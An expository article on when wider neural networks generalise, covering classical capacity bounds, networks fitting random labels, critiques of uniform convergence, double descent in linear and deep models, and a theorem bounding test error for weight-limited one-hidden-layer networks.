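# When does making a neural network wider guarantee good test accuracy?

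## What does it mean for a network to generalise, and when is it over-parameterised?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, also called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the function's outputs with the correct answers for a collection of examples, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and changes the weights until the two agree. A network generalises when it is also accurate on examples from the same source that were not used in training. This is the accuracy that matters, because the answers for the training examples are already known. Many modern networks have far more parameters than training examples, enough to memorise any set of answers. They still generalise, although classical learning theory does not guarantee that they will.

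The puzzle already appears in networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network takes an input x, a list of d numbers (784 of them for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels), and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_W σ(w_W·x + b_W) + c

Each of the W terms is a hidden neuron, and W is the width. The activation function σ is commonly the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so the network has p = W(d + 2) + 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the network predicts the sign of f(x), and the margin y·f(x), the label times the output, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The hypothesis class is the set of functions that the architecture can compute as its weights vary over their allowed range. Widening the network enlarges this set, because a wide network can compute any function a narrower one can by setting its extra a's to zero.

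The training error is the share of the N training examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same distribution, which researchers estimate on held-back data. The number of mistakes changes in jumps, so an algorithm has no slope to follow, and training instead minimises a smoother penalty, the loss. For two classes the usual loss is cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is 0.69 when the margin y·f(x) is 0, 0.02 when it is 4, and 4.02 when it is −4. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a function from the hypothesis class with the smallest average loss on the training data. If the weights can grow without limit, such a function may not exist, because once every example is classified correctly, doubling the a's and c doubles all the margins and lowers the loss again. *Generalizability of Neural Networks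 Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) keeps every parameter between −1 and 1, which guarantees a minimiser.

A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that 2N + d weights are enough for a two-layer ReLU network to match any labels on N distinct inputs of dimension d. Their construction gives every neuron the same direction, chosen so that the N inputs land at different positions along it, and sets the thresholds so that one neuron switches on just before each input in turn. Each neuron is then zero on all earlier inputs, so one can choose the output weights in order, each fitting its own example without changing the output on earlier ones. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels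 this takes 120,784 weights, a small number by current standards.

### Three sources of error

A trained network can fall short of the best possible predictor for three separate reasons, which Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add up as

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best function in the hypothesis class. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a function by its loss on N examples, because the true average loss over the distribution is unknown. Optimisation error arises when the algorithm stops short of the minimum.

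Extra width can only lower the approximation error or leave it unchanged. In the classical account, extra width raises the estimation error, because a larger function class offers more ways to match the sample by chance, and more data lowers that error. Bottou and Bousquet give no fixed direction for the effect of width on optimisation error.

Let the expressing width W0 be the width of a small network that classifies the whole data distribution correctly with a margin of at least c. At any width from W0 upwards, some network in the class makes no mistakes, so extra width cannot reduce the approximation error. If a network ten times wider has better test accuracy, the gain must come from lower estimation or optimisation error. Classical theory, however, predicts that estimation error grows with width. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that the training loss has a unique minimiser.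 But an over-parameterised network can have many minimisers with different test errors, so its estimation error depends on which one training returns.

### The classical bound, with numbers

The standard way to control estimation error is uniform convergence, which means showing that training loss is close to test loss (the expected loss on the distribution) for every function in the class at once. The lecture notes *Generalization* (2024) explain why this is enough for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The function ERM selects has a training loss no higher than that of the best function in the class, so its test loss can exceed the best function's by at most twice the largest gap between training and test loss.

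The largest gap is easy to bound for a finite class. Suppose someone has 100 fixed networks and keeps whichever fits N = 60,000 examples best. With probability at least 1 − δ, all 100 gaps are below √((ln 100 + ln(2/δ)) / 2N), which is about 0.8 percentage points for δ = 0.05. The number of candidates enters the bound only through its logarithm.

A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, but on a given sample they produce only finitely many patterns of labels, and theorists count those instead. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension V is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter some sets of three points and no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The resulting bound, in the form that Yu and colleagues quote, is

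|test error − training error| < √( (8V ln(2eN/V) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / N ),

a gap of order √(V/N), up to a logarithm. For ReLU networks with p parameters and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that V is at most of order p·L·log p, and that some networks come close to that ceiling. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that V is typically at least p.

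Take N = 60,000 images with d = 784, the size of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and two classes. Setting V = p is generous to the bound, and δ = 0.05 gives:

| Width W | Parameters p | √(p/N) alone | Full bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 787 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1,573 | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 7,861 | 0.36 | 1.98 |
| 77 | 60,523 | 1.00 | 3.69 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous because it holds for any network, including one that guesses. With its constants, the bound is vacuous at any width of two or more. Even without them, it becomes vacuous at width 77, where parameters begin to outnumber examples, and √(p/N) alone is 3.6 at width 1,000. Dziugaite and Roy place this threshold at 72 hidden units on MNIST. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires N well above p log p in shallow networks, but here p ln p passes the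 60,000 training examples at width nine. Better constants would not help much, since any bound that only rises with p has the wrong shape for the test error of real networks, which can fall, peak and fall again as the networks grow (double descent).

Rademacher complexity is a more flexible measure. Give each training input a random sign s₁, …, s_N, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in the class can match them:

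Rad(H) = average over random signs of the maximum over h in H of (1/N) Σ sᵢ h(xᵢ).

For a class H of classifiers with outputs ±1, the empirical Rademacher complexity Rad(H) runs from about 0, when the class cannot follow random signs, to 1, when it can reproduce any of them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training examples, the gap between test and training error is at most Rad(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2N). Unlike the VC dimension, Rad(H) depends on the actual inputs, and it can stay small however many parameters there are. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most R, it is at most BR/√N, whatever the dimension. Small weights can therefore limit the gap between test and training error, as a small parameter count did in the older theory.

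### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues ran the test that the definition of Rademacher complexity describes. They took standard image classifiers and trained each one twice by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual algorithm, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. One run used the true labels. In the other, a random class replaced the label of every image, so that there was nothing to learn. The architecture, the images and the training settings stayed the same. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and without explicit regularisation (added penalties or tricks meant to prevent overfitting), the accuracies in percent were:

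| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Alexnet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four also fitted the true training labels perfectly. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of guessing, as more labels were corrupted. The networks also fitted the training set when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on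 the training set and 0.11% on the test set.

Capacity alone cannot explain these results. A measure such as VC dimension depends on the architecture and N, which are identical in the two runs, so it gives both the same bound. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that covers both runs is therefore at least 90 points, which is uninformative for the run with true labels. Rademacher complexity over the full class is also uninformative, because Rad(H) is close to 1 if a network can fit any labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much an algorithm's output changes when one training example changes, also ignores the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

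Explicit regularisation alone does not explain why these networks generalise. On ImageNet, the larger Inception network scored 77.84% on the test set with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and 59.80% without them. This is a substantial drop, but 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training reaches. Much of the later theory took this route, replacing the full hypothesis class with a smaller one, such as networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

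### Uniform convergence on the networks that training finds

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that this approach may fail too. In a five-layer network of width 1,024, trained on N MNIST examples one at a time, test error fell roughly as N^(−0.43), while two leading bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as N^0.68. The weights also moved further from their starting point as N increased. The bounds did better with larger batches.

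Their main result is a proof that shrinking the function class need not make uniform convergence bounds useful, even when the class contains only the functions the algorithm returns on typical datasets. In their simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and a very large number D of faint noise coordinates, with D much greater than N. One step of gradient descent on a linear classifier aligns the signal weights correctly, which contributes 4 to the margin of every example, and adds up the noise of all the training inputs in the noise weights. A fresh input has noise unrelated to that sum, so its margin stays near 4 and the test error is close to zero. A training input's own noise is part of the sum, which raises its margin to about 4 + 32 = 36.

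If we flip the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the margin becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Any collection of typical datasets large enough to give a useful bound must therefore contain some dataset and its flipped version. Uniform convergence has to hold for every pair of a returned classifier and a typical dataset, including the classifier trained on the original dataset paired with the flipped one. For that pair, the test error is near 0 and the error on the dataset is 1, so the tightest possible bound on the gap is nearly 1, even though the algorithm rarely makes errors on test data.

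A similar failure occurred in a ReLU network 100,000 neurons wide, trained to separate two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that the decision boundary is simple at large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points that ordinary test points almost never fall in.

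The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and training without explicit regularisation, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. Its counterexample pairs a good classifier with a dataset on which that classifier has high training error. This would not lead anyone to overestimate the classifier, and ERM on that dataset would not have returned it. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) examined the limitation to two-sided bounds in linear regression with noisy labels, a few informative features and an unlimited number of weak, uninformative ones. In this setting, the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly is known to approach the best possible error. Two-sided bounds fail here too, but a bound that covers only predictors with zero training error and small weights succeeds. Both conditions are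 needed, because some small-weight predictors have huge gaps and so do some exact fits. The result supports a narrower form of uniform convergence, but the theorem covers only one linear model with Gaussian data. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) had proposed a different solution, which applies the uniform bound to a less data-dependent substitute for the classifier and accounts for the difference separately.

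Some researchers, including Wilson (2025) in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agree that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain generalisation, but think the search should have started with older bounds that don't depend on the size of the class. These bounds give each function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. They then use ln(1/P(h)) in place of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so this term is small for a function with a large prior weight, however many others the network could compute. Dziugaite and Roy used a bound of this family, known as PAC-Bayes, to prove upper limits of 16–22% on test error for a two-class version of MNIST, using networks with far more parameters than examples. The true error was around 3%, and the bound applies to a network with randomly perturbed weights, not the original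 one. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. The disagreement continues, and *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes uniform-convergence bounds as vacuous at practical scale.

### Every minimiser, some minimiser, or the one found

When the training loss has many minimisers, "minimising the training loss is enough" can mean three different things.

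- **Every minimiser generalises.** This is the strongest claim, and the one that uniform convergence would deliver. Without limits on the weights it is false for wide networks. Apply the construction of Zhang and colleagues to 60,000 training images with correct labels plus 10,000 test images with wrong ones: a network with 140,784 weights has zero training error and misclassifies the entire test set. Yu and colleagues nevertheless prove a version of the claim for cross-entropy with weights between −1 and 1, provided that N and W are both large enough relative to W0.
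- **Some minimiser generalises.** If the goal is only to minimise the number of training mistakes, this holds as soon as W reaches W0, because the small network that classifies the whole distribution correctly also makes no mistakes on any sample from it. It is of little use to anyone who cannot tell that minimiser from the rest. With cross-entropy even this weak claim can fail, since in a narrow network the function with the lowest loss on the sample may not be one of the accurate ones.
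- **The minimiser found by gradient descent generalises.** This may be true when the "every" claim is false, if the algorithm has an implicit bias, a tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well.

Experiments mostly provide evidence about the last of these. SGD reached a solution with 85.75% test accuracy when training the small Inception network on CIFAR10, but no number of such runs could rule out a worse solution that fits the same 50,000 images just as well. One minimiser with poor test accuracy is enough to refute the "every" claim for its class.

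## What happens to test error as a model grows past the point where it fits its data?

Suppose we train a series of increasingly wide networks on the same N examples, each until its loss stops falling. The small networks get some training examples wrong, but from a certain size onwards, called the interpolation threshold, every network fits them all. In many experiments, test error falls at first, rises towards the threshold, then falls again beyond it, often below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this shape double descent. The textbook explanation covers only the first fall and the rise, in which extra parameters help to capture the pattern and then start to capture accidents of the sample. Every network past the threshold has zero training error, so the second fall depends on which of the many perfect fits training finds.

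### The curve and its history

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the double descent curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their cleanest experiment used a network with one hidden layer. They fixed its hidden weights at random values and trained only the p output weights. With squared-error loss, this is linear regression on p random features, so one can compute a global minimiser exactly. Past the threshold, many weight vectors reach zero training loss, and the paper uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution.

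On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error fell and then rose as the number of features approached 10,000, where the model fitted every training digit but could not classify new ones. With more features, accuracy recovered and overtook that of the best small model, and the limit of infinitely many features beat every finite number. The length of the weight vector also peaked at the threshold and then shrank. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, 40 random ReLU features gave a jagged fit with a rescaled weight length of about 695, while 4,000 gave a smoother fit with a length of about 159. Belkin and colleagues explain the second drop in test error by arguing that a larger class of functions contains more perfect fits, so the smallest weights that achieve one are smaller, and that small weights here mean a smooth function, which suits data like handwritten digits.

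They found a similar curve when they trained both layers of a two-layer network on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, the network had 40,000 numbers to match, and the threshold appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden neurons. By the same count, a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, and they concluded that the classical U-shaped curve describes many ImageNet models better. But this count seems to overstate what classification needs, since Zhang and colleagues' far smaller Inception network fitted nearly all of its random ImageNet labels.

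Researchers studied double descent before it had that name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) goes back to 1989, when Vallet, Cailton and Refregier studied minimum-norm solutions for learning Boolean functions. Wilson traces the idea at least to the physicist Manfred Opper, some three decades before Belkin and colleagues. Belkin and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features and almost always smoothed or penalised richer models, which hides the peak in test error.

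### Deep networks, training time and sample size

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the curve in standard architectures. They varied k in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network whose four blocks have widths k, 2k, 4k and 8k, with k = 64 in the usual version. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and no weight penalty. They also varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network, trained with stochastic gradient descent, and of Transformers for translation, where they changed the size of the internal word vectors. In some runs they gave a share of the training images random wrong labels, fixed before training began.

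| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 10%, 15%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR10 | Five-layer, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR10 | Five-layer, SGD | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
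| German–English and English–French translation | Transformer | none | yes | no |

When test error peaked as width increased, the peak was at the width where training error reached about zero. Wrong labels, more examples, and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) make the training set harder to fit, and each moved both this threshold and the peak to larger widths. VC dimension cannot predict this shift because it does not depend on the labels.

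*Deep Double Descent* suggests that at the threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit its training data, there is effectively one network that fits, and forcing it to fit a few bad labels badly damages its predictions elsewhere. A much wider network has many perfect fits, and SGD can find one that absorbs the bad labels with little damage. In an experiment that supports this explanation, a majority vote of five separately trained networks improved test error most near the threshold, where individual networks should be most sensitive to noise. The paper does not treat wrong labels as essential, since test error also peaked on CIFAR100 and translation without added label noise. It treats added noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can easily express.

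*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) puts width, training time and sample size on one scale by defining the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of at most ε. Test error should peak where this number is close to N, the number of training examples. Training for longer raises the effective model complexity, so a sufficiently wide network can cross the threshold during a single run. Its test error falls, rises as training error nears zero, then falls again. For a network of medium width, which can only just fit the data, test error falls and then rises, so stopping early works best. The hypothesis is imprecise because ε = 0.1 was chosen by rule of thumb, and the paper gives no formula for how far the effective model complexity must be from N to fall outside the peak region.

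Adding training data raises the model size at which a network can just fit its data. For some Transformer sizes near this threshold, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse translations than training on 4,000. For some five-layer networks on CIFAR10, four times as many images did not reduce test error. More data did help models whose size was not near the threshold.

### Why the peak sits at the threshold

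Linear regression shows the mechanism, because every quantity in it has a formula. Let each input be a list of p independent features with mean 0 and variance 1; such features are called isotropic, since no direction is special. The label is y = β·x plus noise of variance σ², and the true weight vector β has squared length r². The excess error of an estimate β̂ is the average of (β̂·x − β·x)² over fresh inputs, which here equals the squared distance between β̂ and β. Write γ = p/N, so that the threshold is at γ = 1. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that, as N and p grow in proportion, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution tends to

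σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, least squares has a unique solution with no systematic error, so all the error in its estimate of β comes from noise. Along each principal direction of the training inputs, the method estimates β's component by dividing the covariance between inputs and labels by the variance of the inputs, which magnifies the noise where that variance is small. In random data, the variance along the least varied direction is about (1 − √γ)², against an average of 1 across all directions. That is 0.086 at γ = 0.5 but 0.0026 at γ = 0.9, where the noise's contribution to the error in that direction is magnified about 380 times. The average magnification across directions is 1/(1 − γ). Each of the p directions contributes σ²/N before magnification, so the total error from noise is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

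Above the threshold, the N training inputs span only N of the p directions. The minimum-norm solution is zero in the others, so it loses a share 1 − N/p of the signal, which gives the error term r²(1 − 1/γ). As γ grows, the inputs vary more evenly along the directions they span. The smallest variance, (√γ − 1)², rises from 0.0024 at γ = 1.1 to 0.17 at γ = 2, so the noise term shrinks.

With σ² = 0.2 and r² = 1:

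| γ = p/N | Magnified noise | Lost signal | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 1.1 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Predicting zero for every input would give an excess error of 1, so near the threshold the fitted model is worse than always predicting zero. The peak comes entirely from noise, since with σ² = 0 the formula gives zero error up to γ = 1 and a steady rise afterwards.

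The same formula describes the effect of sample size, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With p fixed at 500, the excess error rises from 0.70 with 250 examples to 2.11 with 455, then falls to 0.20 with 1,000.

The second descent is specific to the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent converges to when started from zero weights. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in the p − N directions perpendicular to all of them. If v is any vector in those directions, the weights β̂ + v fit the training data equally well, but their excess error grows without limit as v gets longer. So for every γ above 1, some global minimisers of the training loss have arbitrarily large test error, and widening the model only adds directions in which v can point.

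### When the larger model wins

In this model, test error never falls as low in the second descent as in the first. Past the threshold, the lowest excess error is 0.69, at γ = 1.8, whereas below the threshold the excess error goes to zero as γ does. The setup favors small models because even a few features are assumed to contain the whole signal. A larger model has the same signal spread over more coordinates and the same N examples to find it with. Widening a neural network is different, because the new neurons can supply features that the narrow network did not have.

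Hastie and colleagues also consider the case where the p observed features carry only a share κ of the signal. The missing part, r²(1 − κ), adds directly to the error and also acts as extra label noise, because the model cannot account for it. In the formula, σ² becomes σ² + r²(1 − κ) and r² becomes r²κ. As p grows, κ rises, so adding features reduces both the missing signal and the effective noise.

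Whether the best model is below or above the threshold depends on how quickly added features capture the signal. This example keeps σ² = 0.2 and r² = 1 and sets the missing share of the signal to (1 + γ)^(−a), one of the forms they study. With a = 1.5, added features capture the signal slowly. The best model below the threshold, at γ = 0.1, has an excess error of 0.985, hardly better than predicting zero. After a peak above 5, the error falls to its lowest point, 0.866 at γ = 3.5, then rises slowly back towards 1. With a = 5, a modest number of features captures most of the signal, and the best model below the threshold has a much lower excess error (0.44, at γ = 0.4) than the best one above it (0.70).

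In another of their models, the label depends on a few hidden factors and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, and in natural settings the error falls throughout the range past the threshold, reaching its lowest value as γ goes to infinity. This model most closely matches what experimenters see in neural networks. But a very wide network behaves like a linear model on fixed features only when training barely changes its weights (the kernel regime), and Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change how interpolating models behave.

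### Tuned regularisation and early stopping

Ridge regression avoids dividing by the tiny variances that can produce the peak. It adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, to the average squared error. The division is then by the variance plus λ, so a direction with variance 0.0026 no longer magnifies anything much. In the isotropic model the best λ is σ²γ/r², for example 0.18 at γ = 0.9. With this choice the four excess errors in the table fall from 0.20, 1.80, 2.09 and 0.70 to 0.15, 0.32, 0.40 and 0.62. The peak is replaced by a gentle rise, because in this model a larger p makes the problem harder.

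Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove a version in which the problem stays fixed and only the model grows. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors of dimension d, and a model of size p is trained on only their projection onto a random p-dimensional subspace. With the best ridge penalty λ for each size, the expected test error of ridge regression never increases as p grows. This holds for every true weight vector, number of training examples N, dimension d and positive noise level, not just in the limit of large sizes. They also prove that when the model uses every coordinate, adding a training example never increases the expected test error, given the best λ for each sample size.

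Their proofs assume isotropic data, and the sample-size result does not hold in general without that assumption. In one counterexample with two features, 98% of inputs activate a clean feature whose label is always 1, and 2% activate a noisy feature whose label is +20 or −20 at random. The same ridge penalty λ applies to both features, so its best value is a compromise between them. With λ tuned optimally, the expected error rises from under 8.157 with one training example to over 8.179 with two.

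For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR100 with different strengths of weight decay, which applies the same penalty to a network's weights. With little or no weight decay, the curve of test error against width had a peak. With the best strength at each width, test error was "largely monotonic". No single strength was best at every width, so someone who tunes the penalty once and then widens the network can still see test error peak.

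Stopping training early has a similar effect, because a network that never reaches zero training error never reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, describes the peak as occurring without early stopping or regularisation. In those experiments, however, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues still found a peak in test error as width increased for ResNet18 on CIFAR100 with no added label noise, even when they stopped training each network when its test error was lowest.

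Regularisation also changes which size is best. In the version of Hastie and colleagues' model where features miss part of the signal, optimally tuned ridge regression does best near γ = 1, where the unpenalised solution does worst. In the hidden-factor model, it does best at very large γ, where the ideal penalty shrinks to zero. So the size at which unpenalised error peaks is a poor guide to the best size with a penalty.

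### Is the curve an artefact of counting parameters?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the curve in the non-neural examples appears only because the horizontal axis combines two quantities. They revisited Belkin and colleagues' experiments and varied each quantity separately.

The clearest case is decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree by adding leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so past that point they added parameters by averaging several full-grown trees. Test error follows an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves are added with the number of trees fixed, and only falls as trees are added with the number of leaves fixed. Joining the first curve to the second produces double descent,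 and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

In regression on random features, adding features has a different effect once their number p exceeds the number of training examples N, though this is not obvious. Curth and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution is then identical to ordinary least squares on N combinations of the features, and that these combinations depend on the inputs but not the labels. The number of coefficients fitted to the labels therefore grows with p up to N and then stops, and further features only improve the N combinations. Curth and colleagues also fixed the number of combinations below N and then added features, which let them shift the peak in test error, erase it, or produce several. Test error even fell a second time in models that never fit their training data.

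They replace the raw count with an effective number of parameters. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is N times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. For a method that averages the k nearest neighbours, it is N/k. Measured on test inputs, the effective number falls past the switch, and plotting test error against it gives U-shaped curves.

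In the isotropic model, the effective number for a fresh input is Nγ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and N/(γ − 1) above it, which is the noise term of the excess error divided by σ²/N. It equals N at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, although a raw count would make the larger model four times as complex. That supports Curth and colleagues. But the measure is itself the sensitivity to noise, so a peak caused by noise is bound to disappear when plotted against it. Although the plot correctly describes why large models do well, it gives no independent way to predict how large a model should be before looking at the inputs and the fitted method.

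Curth and colleagues deliberately leave out deep networks. Their analysis applies directly to a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer, because that is the regression they study, and approximately to networks in the kernel regime. It is less clear whether the analysis applies to networks that learn their features. The paper's split relies on feature combinations that do not depend on the labels, and feature learning makes them depend on the labels.

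The deep-network experiments support part of the objection. The peak moves when label noise or augmentation changes while the architecture stays the same, so parameter count alone cannot determine its position. But the peak is more than a side effect of plotting against parameters, because it also appears when a single network of fixed size is trained for longer. The person choosing an architecture also sets its width, not its effective complexity. If test error rises between two widths under the intended training recipe, plotting it against a different quantity doesn't change that.

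### Later measurements

Later work has made the peak look less universal. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that over-parameterised networks had consistently lower test error than smaller ones. Added label noise raised the error, strengthened the peak and shifted it to larger models, as in the 2019 experiments, but some settings had no peak at the threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical relevance of double descent. It argues that early stopping and SGD normally remove the effect, which may be why it generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers or language models improve with size.

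The fall in error at large widths has held up better than the peak. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR10 and MNIST. Past the threshold, the larger networks generalised better and settled in flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Johannsen suggests that wide networks do better partly because flat minima are easier to find. But the figures linking flatness to accuracy, a gap of 1.61 percentage points and an 11.8-fold difference in curvature, come from comparing small and large training batches, so they do not show that flatness causes the second descent. Wilson instead argues that larger models with a similar training loss can be easier to compress, so PAC-Bayes bounds that are tighter for more compressible models can track the second descent.

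Some theory also covers networks with more than two layers. *Path Regularization* (Hao Yu, 2025) proves an upper bound on the test error of multilayer networks that itself has a double-descent shape, without requiring infinite width or a particular training algorithm. The bound applies to networks that globally minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the products of weights along paths from input to output, not to whatever SGD finds without the penalty. An upper bound can have a peak where the true error has none, and the CIFAR100 experiments with tuned weight decay give reason to suspect that this can happen when the loss includes a penalty.

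## How can a wider network come with a better guarantee of test accuracy?

A double descent curve shows the test error of only one solution at each network size, such as the minimum-norm fit or the one SGD reaches. A guarantee for every minimiser of the training loss is much stronger, but it is impossible for wide networks without limits on the weights. Yu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for networks whose weights all lie between −1 and 1, and their bound on test error shrinks as the network gets wider.

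### The theorem

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of W neurons that sort inputs from the cube [0,1]^d into two classes and minimise cross-entropy. The classes must be a positive distance apart, which rules out label noise and overlapping classes.

The other condition, on the difficulty of the task, is that a network of the expressing width W0 can solve it with a margin of at least c while keeping within the same weight limits. Yu and colleagues call c the confidence, but it is a raw output, not a probability. A margin of 1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 73% for the right class. They show that some W0 and c > 0 exist for any two separated classes. A ReLU network with unrestricted weights can always classify them correctly, and if its largest weight is A > 1, rescaling it to fit the limits divides its output by A². A task with a sharp, intricate boundary therefore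 still meets the condition, but with a tiny c or a huge W0.

Under these conditions, for any width W ≥ W0 + 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ over the N training examples, every ReLU network that minimises the training loss satisfies

test error ≤ constant × [ W0/(cW) + d(W0 + c)√(ln 4d) / (c√N) + √(ln(2/δ)/N) ].

The width term, which contains W, falls as the network grows. The data term, which contains d, falls as the number of examples grows and does not depend on W. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample and is usually negligible. For an activation function other than ReLU, the data term is multiplied by the function's steepest slope.

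The error falls below ε if W is at least of order W0/(cε) and N is at least of order (d(W0 + c)√(ln 4d)/(cε))², plus a small term for δ. Halving the target error therefore doubles the sufficient width and quadruples the sufficient number of examples. The bound on N does not depend on W, so with enough examples the network can be made arbitrarily wide without losing the guarantee, whereas a VC bound would eventually become vacuous. The difficulty of the task affects these requirements almost entirely through W0/c, the number of neurons needed to produce one unit of margin.

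A corollary compares the minimiser with the most accurate network of the same width. Their accuracies differ by at most the bound above, simply because no accuracy exceeds 1. So in a wide enough network with enough data, minimising the loss is nearly as good as maximising accuracy directly, but in a narrow network the two goals can conflict.

### Stacking copies of a small network

The proof starts from f₀, the small network that solves the task. Its constant term can become one more neuron with zero input weights, which brings the total to W0 + 1 neurons. A network of width W can hold k = ⌊W/(W0 + 1)⌋ copies of f₀ side by side, with any leftover neurons set to zero, so that it computes k·f₀(x). Every weight is still between −1 and 1, but the margin on every example is now at least kc, so the average training loss is at most ln(1 + e^(−kc)). With c = 1 and 12 copies, this bound is about 0.000006.

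The minimiser may look nothing like this stack, but its loss cannot be higher, so few training examples can have small margins. An example with a margin of kc/2 or less has a loss of at least ln(1 + e^(−kc/2)), which is roughly e^(−kc/2) and far above the average. Therefore at most a fraction e^(2 − kc/2) of the training examples can have such a margin, which is 1.8% for 12 copies.

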